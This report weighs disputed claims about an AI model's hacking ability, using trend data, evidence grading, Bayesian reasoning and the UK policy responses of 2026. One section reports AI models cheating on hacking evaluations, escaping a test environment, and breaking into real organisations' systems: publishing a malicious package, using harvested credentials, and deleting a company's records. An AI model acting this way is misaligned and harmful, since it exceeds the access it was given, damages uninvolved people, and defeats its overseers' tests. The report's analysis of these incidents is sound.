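Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's 80% horizons passed through part of this easier range, since AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. If hacking tasks resemble METR's software tasks, some of the speed-up that AISI measured may have occurred because horizons are easier to extend in this range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so claims about how fast AI is improving have no firm scale.

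Epoch AI's index doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans, but it depends partly on scores that developers reported for their own models. One of the benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead was Anthropic's own test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The model's perfect score on that test comes from Anthropic's remark that it exploited every vulnerability. The lead doesn't depend on that remark alone, because ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks also contributed to it.

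Models can also cheat, and in July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If newer models cheat more successfully, part of the measured growth comes from cheating rather than ability. METR looks for cheating and has people review suspect runs before it publishes results, which should catch some of it.

These problems give little reason to doubt the direction of the trend. To produce a false rise, the errors would have to grow steadily from one generation of models to the next, in tests that AISI, METR and Lyptus Research ran separately. Cheating could do that, but saturated tests and low token limits hide progress by the newest models, so correcting for them would make the rise steeper. Lewis's objection is a good argument against a precise doubling time, but a newer model that completes harder tasks than an older one is still better at those tasks, whatever the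 units. The slope is much less certain, and the data don't support planning around a single doubling time.

The last shared error is in interpreting the rise. The tests had no active defenders, so the hospital group can't convert a longer horizon into a known increase in its monthly chance of attack. More tests of the same kind, on any number of models, would not make that possible.

### Break-ins during tests

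Some evidence about real systems comes from unplanned incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 4 August, AISI reported an incident of its own, in which Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in AISI's case had deliberately given the model internet access.

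In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. In all four, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real.

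None of the four incidents involved the disputed model. The fourth is the most useful here because an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026, about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

These cases show that the skills in the benchmarks sometimes carry over to real systems, but not how often. Calculating a success rate would require a count of the failed attempts. Dividing the four cases by the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched would be meaningless, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacking a live system. The models attacked whichever systems they happened to reach, and those may have had weak defences. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and worked for between about 10 and 34 hours per run. An attacker using a commercial product would have to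 get past those safeguards, while one using an open-weight model mostly would not.

After these incidents, the hospital group can no longer defend the top row of its table by saying that AI models do well in artificial tests but cannot break into anything real. The chief could still argue that such attacks will be rare.

### How far open-weight models lag

A developer can limit who uses its best model, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The time open-weight models take to match the best restricted models therefore gives a rough idea of how long access limits keep an ability scarce.

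*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap had grown by a day each day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

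The lag still depends on benchmarks, but only on the order in which models reach a score. Stretching or squeezing the scale would leave the dates unchanged, so Lewis's complaint about units doesn't apply. The choice of benchmarks matters, though. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The lag is longer when measured from the day a company first has an ability.

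Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than Raschka's figure for the best model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it, but on simulated networks it matched only the older Opus 4.5. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best open-weight model can handle tasks about a third to a little over half as long as the best closed model can. AISI cautioned that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the April jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

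Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result on real software, an October report in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases. The model started from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. This fills part of the gap in the doubters' case, because in the spring they had shown only that cheap models could recognise flaws. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but it is also what an attacker would do against an organisation that is slow to patch.

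The Firefox result complicates the hospital group's patching programme, because faster patching cannot stop an attack that comes before the update. The worked example was based on the programme removing all of the extra risk. If it removed only four-fifths, a six-month delay would cost an expected $1.92 million instead of $2.4 million. That is still more than the programme's $1.5 million price, but the group would also need defences for unpatched machines, such as cutting old systems off from the rest of the network.

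## Weighing claims whose evidence differs in quality

The hospital group's security chief now has a developer's announcement, a government institute's tests, experiments by rival vendors, a scan of one program and an index built from about fifteen benchmarks. Some of these deserve far more weight than others, so counting how many favour each side would be a mistake. The chief needs a way to grade each piece of evidence and then combine the graded evidence with the trend.

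### Grading the evidence

Who made a measurement matters mostly because of what they stand to gain. Anthropic benefits if customers think its model is exceptional. AISLE benefits if they think cheap models and AISLE's own software do nearly as well, so sceptics can have a commercial stake too. Evidence is more convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever publishes it. For example, AISLE's founder reported that cheap models raised false alarms in 13 of 19 runs on corrected code, and that result is easier to trust than the successes AISLE reported.

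One genuine success shows that a model can do something, even if the tester made little effort, but a failure shows little unless the tester gave the model enough attempts, tools and compute to succeed. When AISI raised its compute limit, the leading model's time horizon grew sevenfold, so a failure under the lower limit would have been poor evidence that the model lacked the ability.

Access and repeatability matter as well. The table applies these questions to four results from the Mythos dispute.

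| Evidence | Who measured, and their stake | Access | Can others repeat it? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 Firefox exploits | Anthropic, which developed the model | Full | Only with access to the model | Hundreds of attempts |
| Simulated company networks | AISI, which sells nothing | Ran the model itself | Only with the model and AISI's networks | Ten attempts per network, with a cap on computing |
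| Scan of curl | An unnamed operator, with curl's maintainers checking the report | Maintainers saw only the report | Only with access to the model | One pass |
| Cheap models recognising known flaws | AISLE, which sells a rival system | Public models, but not Mythos Preview | Yes, and Semgrep ran a harder version | A few runs per model |

None of the four is good in every respect. AISI's result is probably the best evidence about the model itself, while AISLE's is the easiest to check.

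Intelligence services have a similar problem with informants, and many use the Admiralty Code, a system from British naval intelligence that gives every report two grades. A letter grades the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge yet. A number grades the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can judge. The two grades can differ because reliable sources sometimes pass on bad reports and unreliable ones are sometimes right. Analysts keep the grades separate to avoid bias, according to SANS, which trains security professionals.

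The chief might have graded Anthropic's April announcement C2: C because the company was a fairly reliable source with a large stake in the claim, and 2 because the trend made the claim probable. A tester with no track record would get F rather than E, because nobody has yet caught that person in an error.

A good record of accuracy can also mislead. *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of how intelligence analysts use informants, points out that an adversary can supply many true but unimportant reports before telling one damaging lie. Even if a developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, years of accurately reporting routine benchmark scores show little about how it will describe the result that matters most to its business.

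### A claim that failed

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. A reader who graded only the source might have given it an A because of MIT's name.

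The figure came from 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. The paper lists eight criminal groups that it describes as using AI, and those groups' attacks total exactly 2,272. The authors evidently counted every attack by these groups, without showing that AI played any part in the attack.

The paper's evidence about the groups was also weak. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, it cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", although the count was supposed to cover 2023 and 2024. LockBit, the largest group, accounted for another 815 attacks. If the evidence for just these two groups fails, the share drops from 81% to 41%.

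Others then repeated the figure with more confidence. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said the researchers had been "able to determine" that AI powered 80% of ransomware attacks. In September, Sivesind's trade-press article *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) said the number rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". Because both repeated the original figure, the three documents provide only one piece of evidence.

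Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose the chief had given the claim a 5% chance of being true, and thought researchers would publish it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The probability that the claim is true and gets published is then 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the probability that it is false and gets published is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The first is 32% of the total, so reading the paper should raise the chief's estimate from 5% to 32%. The newsletter and the article should add nothing, because their writers would have repeated the figure either way. If the chief mistook the three documents for independent findings, each with the same error rates, the estimate would rise to 97%.

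Security researchers checked the claim. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called the findings almost complete nonsense. He noted that the paper described Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as driven by AI. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website, saying it was being updated. Siegel responded that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more in ransomware attacks, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare.

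Siegel's weaker claim may still be right. The critics attacked the 80% figure and the evidence for it, but they did not show that criminals' use of AI had stopped growing. When a claim fails, the sensible estimate is whatever the other evidence supports, which is not necessarily the opposite of the claim.

News of the withdrawal needs the same check for a shared origin. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* and TechRadar both credit The Register, a technology news site, so they are not two independent reports. Sometimes the reported attack was not an attack. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, security analysts mistook a university team's proof of concept for real malware, although it wouldn't work outside a laboratory.

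Agreement between independent sources is valuable evidence, especially when they agree on details. If two people independently guess a seven-digit number, they have a one in ten million chance of matching, so a match is striking even if neither is reliable. On a yes-or-no question, seven people guessing independently will all say yes about 0.8% of the time. Several commentators agreeing that a model is dangerous is therefore weaker evidence than two testers separately reporting the same flaw in the same file.

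Detail from a single source does not have this value, though it often persuades people. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of "Curveball", an Iraqi defector who described mobile weapons laboratories to German intelligence before the 2003 Iraq war. German and American officials believed him partly because his account was so detailed, but no independent witness supported it.

### A claim that was partly confirmed

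The claim about Mythos Preview held up better because other people could eventually check parts of it. By June, Epoch AI had confirmed the half about building exploits but not the half about finding flaws.

Two new tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, made the difference. ExploitBench has 41 real flaws in a browser component and gives a model partial credit for how far it gets with each one. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, but a perfect score is impossible because some cannot be exploited in the way the test requires. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% of them can. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, then checked other values and found that its results hardly changed for any ceiling of 50% or more. The chief can trust a result more when the analyst has varied a doubtful assumption like this and reported the effect.

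Reports from Anthropic's partners deserve less weight. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. The partners worked on their own systems, so their reports add to Anthropic's own results. But Anthropic had chosen who got access and was paying for much of the use. Palo Alto Networks was also describing several models, including OpenAI's, so its report is better evidence for the trend than for anything special about Mythos Preview.

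The chief should therefore give the two halves of Anthropic's claim different credibility grades. By June, the half about building exploits warranted a 1 or a 2, while the half about finding flaws was still about a 3 ("possibly true"). Anthropic's letter grade need not change, since one partly confirmed claim adds little to its record.

### Combining a claim with the trend

The Admiralty Code gives each report two separate grades, a letter for the source and a number for the claim. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that analysts never combine the two, so they cannot tell whether a B3 report should outweigh a C2. In its Bayesian terms, the number is a prior probability, meaning how likely the claim was before the report arrived. The letter concerns how likely the source was to make the report if the claim is true. Analysts need both, and they also need to know how likely the report was if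 the claim is false.

When the claim is about a quantity, such as how many months a model is ahead of the trend, the combination can be a weighted average. Each number's weight is its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The standard deviation measures spread: in a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The formula is:

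estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the prior mean, s is the prior standard deviation, x is the measured value and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error.

New leading models should be on the trend on average, so m is 0 months. If they typically depart from it by about 3 months in either direction, s is 3. Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview at 7 months ahead of it, with an interval that implies a standard deviation of roughly 3. The measurement and the trend then have equal weight, and the estimate is 3.5 months ahead.

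Now suppose the same measurement of 7 months came from a source the chief trusts half as much, with a standard deviation of 6. Weight is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation cuts the measurement's weight to a quarter of the trend's. The measurement then gets one-fifth of the total weight, so the estimate falls to 1.4 months.

When a measurement is far above the average, chance errors are more likely to have raised it than lowered it. Pulling the estimate towards the trend corrects for this and doesn't imply that anyone was dishonest. It doesn't correct for exaggeration, which pushes every measurement the same way. If the chief thinks a source tends to overstate a lead by 2 months, the chief should subtract those 2 months before applying the formula, which lowers the measurement from 7 months to 5 and the estimate from 3.5 months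 to 2.5.

### Allowing for a jump

The weighted average has a serious fault, because it assumes that large departures from the trend almost never happen. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 months, the chance of a model being at least 8 months ahead of the trend is about 1 in 260. The chief would nearly rule out the jump that people are arguing about before looking at any evidence.

A better prior allows for two kinds of model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model is an ordinary one, centred on the trend, and a 10% chance that it is a jump, centred on 8 months ahead. Both kinds have a standard deviation of 3. The calculation for a measured 7, also with a standard deviation of 3, has three steps:

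1. Compare how well each kind predicts the measurement. A 7 is 3.8 times as likely from a jump as from an ordinary model.
2. Update the chance of a jump. The starting odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.8 gives 0.42, which is a probability of about 30%.
3. Average the two estimates. An ordinary model would be 3.5 months ahead and a jump 7.5 months, so the overall estimate is 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 7.5, or about 4.7 months.

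Allowing for a jump raises the estimated lead by little more than a month. But the probability that the model is more than 6 months ahead rises from 12% under the simple weighted average to 31%. An organisation whose defences take months to install should care more about that probability than about the average lead.

Even the less trusted source's measurement of 7, with a standard deviation of 6, raises the chance of a jump, from 10% to 16%. A chief who dismissed the source completely would miss this increase.

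The answer still depends on the starting estimate of 10%, which is hard to defend because there have been too few leading models to establish how often jumps happen. An adviser who starts at 5% ends at 17% after the better measurement, and one who starts at 20% ends at 49%. Both advisers used the same evidence correctly, so the chief may do better with a range than with a single number.

### Matching confidence to the stakes

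Using a range requires deciding how wide to make it. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, addresses this question using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC often gives a range of probabilities and a level of confidence in that range. For example, it reported with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

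Confidence depends on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. Someone who has never seen a particular coin and someone who has watched it land 1,000 times might both put its chance of heads at one half, but the second person has much better evidence for that estimate.

The economist and philosopher Brian Hill turned this idea into a way of making decisions. In his model, a person holds several probability ranges, each inside the next. Bradley and colleagues illustrate it with the chance of rain tomorrow. The best estimate is 40% to 60%, but 30% to 70% deserves more confidence, and 10% to 90% more still, because a wider range is more likely to include the right probability. The stakes determine how much confidence the decision needs, and the person uses the narrowest range that meets that level.

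Ordinary expected-value reasoning does not account for how well supported a probability is. Bradley and colleagues compare boarding a bus without a ticket, at a small risk of a fine, with building a nuclear plant near a town, at a small risk of disaster. If the disaster is 100,000 times worse than the fine and the plant's benefits are 100,000 times greater than a free ride, the standard rule treats the two choices identically. Under Hill's model, a person can accept a rough probability for the bus and demand a better-supported one for the plant.

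The chief can build similar ranges for the chance that Mythos Preview was a jump. The starting chances below are illustrative, and the last column applies the calculation above with a measured lead of 7 months.

| Confidence in the range | Starting chance of a jump | Chance after the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8–12% | 25–34% |
| Medium | 5–20% | 17–49% |
| High | 2–40% | 7–72% |

Suppose a minor precaution costs $2,000 and would save the hospital group $10,000 if the model was a jump. The precaution pays for itself if the chance of a jump is above 20%. Because so little is at stake, the chief can use the narrow range. Every value in that range is above 20%, so the group should take the precaution.

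A second precaution costs $2 million and would save $10 million. It has the same break-even point, but the stakes require using at least the middle range, which puts the expected saving between $1.7 million and $4.9 million. The chief can no longer be sure that the precaution is worth its cost, but most of the range is above the break-even point, so the wider range is not a reason to reject it either. The chief needs a further rule for choosing when the range includes values on both sides of the break-even point.

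In Hill's model, the decision-maker sets how much confidence a given stake requires. The chief should do this before calculating the ranges, since otherwise it is easy to pick whichever width supports the preferred decision.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, argues that nobody has a principled way to sort probabilities into these levels. Climate scientists get different probability distributions because they make different assumptions, and they have no agreed criteria for ranking the results. For most climate variables, they don't have a full set of distributions to rank. The critique also objects to treating confidence as the weight of evidence. If every distribution in the set already reflects all the evidence, a wider set has no more evidence behind it than a narrower one.

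In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), Bradley and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't include a commitment that the critique attributes to it. They add that a version of the procedure has already appeared in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. That is good evidence that experts can use the procedure, but it doesn't show that two teams would sort the same probabilities the same way.

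The objection applies to the hospital group's table too, since another analyst could reasonably have chosen 3% to 25% for the middle row. But to decide on the $2 million precaution, the chief only needs to judge how strong the case is that the chance of a jump exceeds 20%, not rank every possible probability. Given a measured lead of 7 months, anyone who initially put the chance above about 6% should now put it above 20%, so the advisers can limit their argument to whether jumps are rarer than about 6%.

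## Sorting actions by what they cost if the claim is wrong

Whether jumps are rarer than 6% matters only for precautions that would be wasted if Mythos Preview turned out to be an ordinary model. Other precautions would be worthwhile either way. If the security chief identifies these first, the hospital group can start on them while its advisers are still arguing.

### What "no regret" means

A no-regret action is worth its cost in every state under consideration. If it costs C and saves B(s) in state s, then B(s) must be at least C for every s. A low-regret action loses only a little in some states and gains much in others.

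Suppose the hospital group could require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, whenever staff log in from outside. The measure costs $100,000 a year and prevents one serious attack in ten. At the ordinary attack rate of 0.5% a month, the group expects to lose $2.4 million a year (0.005 × 12 × $40 million), so the measure saves $240,000 a year even if Anthropic's claim was overstated. If the claim was accurate and the rate rises to 1.5%, the measure saves $720,000. It saves more than it costs in both cases, so it is a no-regret action.

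The patching programme is harder to classify. The earlier tables assumed that it removed only the extra risk from AI, so its $1.5 million bought nothing if the claim was overstated. That assumption undervalued the programme, because faster patching also stops some ordinary attacks. To pay for itself within a year at the ordinary rate of attacks, the programme would have to prevent 62.5% of them, which would be difficult. If the $1.5 million bought three years of faster patching, preventing 21% would be enough. The chief can find out how long the benefit would last without learning anything more about Mythos Preview.

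The name "no-regret" is a little misleading, because a no-regret action can still leave some regret. These definitions compare an action with doing nothing, whereas regret, as calculated in the next section, compares it with the best action available.

Computer scientists use the term for something else again. In no-regret learning, an algorithm chooses among the same actions over and over and sees the losses after each round. Its regret after T rounds is:

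R(T) = (the algorithm's total loss) − (the total loss of the best single action, chosen in hindsight)

The algorithm is "no-regret" if R(T)/T, its average regret per round, shrinks towards zero as T grows. A standard method gradually shifts its choices towards the actions that have done best so far. With N actions and losses between 0 and 1, it can keep its expected regret below √(T ln N / 2). For ten actions, that is an average of at most 0.11 per round after 100 rounds and 0.011 after 10,000. A program that places advertisements can learn this way, but the hospital group can't, because it won't face the same decision a hundred times and could lose $40 million in a single bad round.

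### Five ways to keep a mistake cheap

In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte described five types of investment that a city could justify whichever climate forecast came true. Each type has a counterpart in security.

Some actions are no-regret in the sense above. A water company that repairs leaking pipes saves water whether the future is wet or dry. Similarly, deleting the accounts of people who have left the hospital group helps whether or not the claim about the model is true, because criminals were using old accounts long before they had AI.

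Hallegatte also favoured options that a city can undo. A ban on building where floods are possible has a cost for as long as it lasts, but the city can lift the ban more easily than it can remove a neighbourhood. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) describes a reversible choice by the British government, which shut down sites in October 2026 to protect the data behind them. People lost the services at once, but officials could restore each site after fixing it.

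Cheap safety margins are a third type of action. Water managers in Copenhagen designed drains for 70% more run-off than they had at the time, because a wider pipe adds little to the bill while the trench is open. Similarly, whenever the hospital group buys medical devices, it can ask the manufacturer to promise security updates within seven days of finding a flaw. It should ask before signing the contract, because the manufacturer has little reason to agree afterwards.

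Hallegatte uses the term "soft strategies" for changes to rules and institutions, such as insurance or a flood-warning system, that serve the same purpose as concrete structures. For the hospital group, one such strategy would be to give the night-shift engineer written permission to disconnect a ward's computers during an attack, and to rehearse this twice a year. This takes some staff time, and the group can rewrite the rule whenever it likes.

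The last type of action shortens the period a decision has to cover. A forester who doubts the forecasts for the end of the century can plant trees that can be cut sooner. The hospital group could lease a device for three years instead of buying it for ten. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of AI models would double about 25 times in ten years and fewer than eight times in three. Nobody can forecast either period well, but the lease lets the group choose again sooner. Leasing probably costs more per year, so it is a low-regret action rather than a no-regret one.

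Hallegatte warned that an adaptation can also cause trouble elsewhere, as when a ski resort makes artificial snow with water that is becoming scarce. AI scanners carry this kind of risk because they could leak information or disrupt the systems they are supposed to protect. *Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for network defenders from New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, therefore advises organisations that scan their own code with AI to limit what the scanner can reach, and preferably to keep it in a test environment.

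### What agencies advised in 2026

Government agencies had to advise thousands of organisations before anyone had settled what Mythos Preview could do. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two British ministers told business leaders in a letter that the model was substantially more capable at attacking systems than any AISI had tested (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They also said AI capabilities were doubling every four months, somewhat faster than AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months. But they wrote that the steps needed against AI attacks were the same as those recommended against traditional ones. They advised boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, rehearse their response to a serious incident, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate and sign up for free warnings of possible attacks.

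About a week later, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same AISI evaluation and described the model as "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones. The public dispute is roughly over whether the model is "substantially" or "incrementally" more capable, yet Ofcom also wanted continued investment in defence.

The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes a 1 May post by Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC. Whitehouse argued that decades of insecure and outdated code had left a large stock of undiscovered flaws, and that AI would help skilled people find many of them in quick succession. He advised organisations to prepare for a rush of updates by dealing first with systems exposed to the internet, automating updates where possible and planning to patch more often. He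 said they might also have to give up some old technology. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software. His argument depends on there being many flaws and better tools for finding them, but not on which company makes the tools.

On 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued a joint statement that did not name any model. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists five actions: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening control over who can log in to what, and preparing for incidents. The agencies wrote that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

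The actions work against weaknesses that attackers were already using, so the case for them did not depend on the Mythos dispute. The urgency came from the overall trend in AI, which holds without the disputed model. However, the agencies' agreement is not independent evidence that the claim was true, because they share information, several rely on AISI's tests, and they would probably have recommended the same five actions in any recent year.

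### NHS England closes its code

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, chose a measure that was not on any of these lists. Its programmers had published thousands of repositories on the website GitHub, as government policy required. Each repository held a program's source code and the record of changes to it. Other public bodies could reuse the code, and anyone could inspect it for mistakes.

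On 29 April 2026, 22 days after Anthropic's announcement, NHS England sent staff a guidance note called SDLC-8. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), the note required every repository to be private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption and had to show an "explicit and exceptional need". NHS England's stated reason was that AI models could now take in and reason about large amounts of code, and it gave Mythos as an example. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of the new models.

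In *Open by Default After AI*, a critique written for supporters of open-source software, Kimmich and John (2026) add that NHS England had received reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing. If so, it was responding to known flaws in its own code as well as to publicity. The dispute may not have been the only cause of its response, though, because NHS England had already removed its open-source policy pages from its website in December 2025, which it described as a routine clean-up.

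#### The objections

Terence Eden, who led work on open technology at NHSX, a former NHS digital unit, published the note's contents on the blog shkspr.mobi and argued that the closure would achieve very little. Most of the repositories held data sets, guidance, research tools and page designs that could not realistically cause a security incident. Other people had already copied the code, and Eden had helped make sure every repository was backed up. AI tools could also analyse finished programs and websites without seeing the source. The NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which millions of people installed, and Eden wrote that this had caused no security incidents.

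The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for public code, added in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that closure would keep out the independent experts who report flaws. Saif Abed, who runs a health-security consultancy, disagreed, telling Digital Health News that the order was a sensible temporary step. But Abed also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan for dealing with it.

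The argument about existing copies is strong for old code but weak for new code. Nobody has a copy of a program that NHS England has yet to write, so keeping its code private would force an attacker to work from the running system, which is slower. The real disagreement is over how much slower, and neither side published a measurement.

#### The government's answer

On 14 May, three days after the deadline, the Government Digital Service and the UK's science and technology department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance did not mention NHS England but addressed the same argument. They accepted that published code can modestly help an attacker and that AI may increase this help, but thought that the number of weaknesses in a system and how long its owner takes to fix them mattered much more. They therefore advised public bodies to keep publishing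 code by default.

A team that wants to close a repository should write a short threat model covering who the attacker is, what they would gain from publication and how harm would realistically follow. Each exception should be narrow, have an end date and need periodic reapproval. The guidance also sets a minimum standard for public systems, including a named owner, a contact for reporting flaws, deadlines for patches and a ban on passwords in code. If a system can't meet the standard, its owner should fix it or retire it, and hiding the code doesn't count as a fix.

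The guidance also warns that closing a repository can become a "one-way door". Changing the setting back takes seconds, but after the code goes private, outsiders stop checking it, teams develop their own versions, and programmers may become careless about what they write in it. The longer the code stays private, the more work it takes to publish it again safely. A closed repository also inconveniences few people from day to day, so there is little pressure to reopen it, whereas people complain within the hour when a hospital website goes offline.

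#### What NHS England did next

Kimmich and John found that NHS England's closures were still partial by 17 May, with counts ranging from nearly 200 repositories to more than 850 depending on the source. The temporary measure was still spreading in November, six months after the order, and Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reported no sign of a reversal. At least 152 repositories had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September, including code for vaccinations and health statistics, and roughly a third had gone since May. Näder works for FSFE, which opposes the closures, and the count might include some projects that had moved or ended.

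That outcome isn't very surprising, because the order had no end date and no test for reopening. NHS England was waiting until it had assessed rapid developments in AI, which have not stopped. Kimmich and John point out that open-weight models match restricted ones within months, so one restricted model soon stops being a reason to keep code closed. NHS England could reply that the danger then comes from more models and the code should stay closed, but on that reasoning the code would never reopen.

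Some later evidence supports its original worry. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reported that the security company ControlPlane had found problems in two-thirds of 349 public-sector codebases. Its researcher used Claude Opus and Sonnet, which are commercial models, so the work did not require Mythos Preview. The Planning Inspectorate had left a working login for all of its shared file sites in public code for 18 months. Publishing the code clearly made that mistake more dangerous. But anyone could have copied the login by then, so the inspectorate needed to cancel it, because making the code private would not have stopped it from working.

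Closing only the repositories with known, unfixed flaws for 30 days would have been a low-regret action, because it would have done little harm if the flaws were minor and given programmers time to repair them if they were serious. Government departments have since tried looking for flaws themselves. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) reports on a trial of AI across 18 departments, which found an average of more than 70 flaws per department. Such a search helps a department only if it has people to fix the flaws.

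### The costs of hurried patching

Almost every agency recommended faster patching, but the outages of November 2026 showed that it has downsides. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, air traffic across the US, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple, and a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Hurried patching explains only some of these failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, who blamed the NSA's outage on patches. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Clayton said that after the resulting patches some systems did "not come back up". The NSA said only that its network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Both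 accounts can be true, because routine maintenance includes installing patches.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives had privately given Congress the same explanation. Better evidence came a week later, when Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, said on the record that he blamed patching in real time for recent glitches at banks (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

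Microsoft's failure fits less well. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the company traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. The fix had evidently been in place for months before it failed, so a few more days of testing might not have caught the defect. The Trump administration said there was no indication that the latest outages were linked.

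The hospital group can estimate the cost of this risk. Patching every 7 days instead of every 30 means about 52 rounds of updates a year instead of 12. Suppose an untested round has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000. Each round then has an expected cost of $10,000, so the 40 extra rounds have an expected cost of $400,000 a year. If staff first install each update on a few unimportant machines and catch three-quarters of the faults there, the extra cost falls to $100,000.

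Because of these outages, the patching programme must now prevent 79% of ordinary attacks to pay for itself in one year at the ordinary attack rate if the group skips testing, or 67% if it tests. That makes it hard to defend as a no-regret action over one year. It is still a low-regret action if the group expects the faster patching to last, since the extra risk from AI would cost an expected $4.8 million a year if the claim was accurate.

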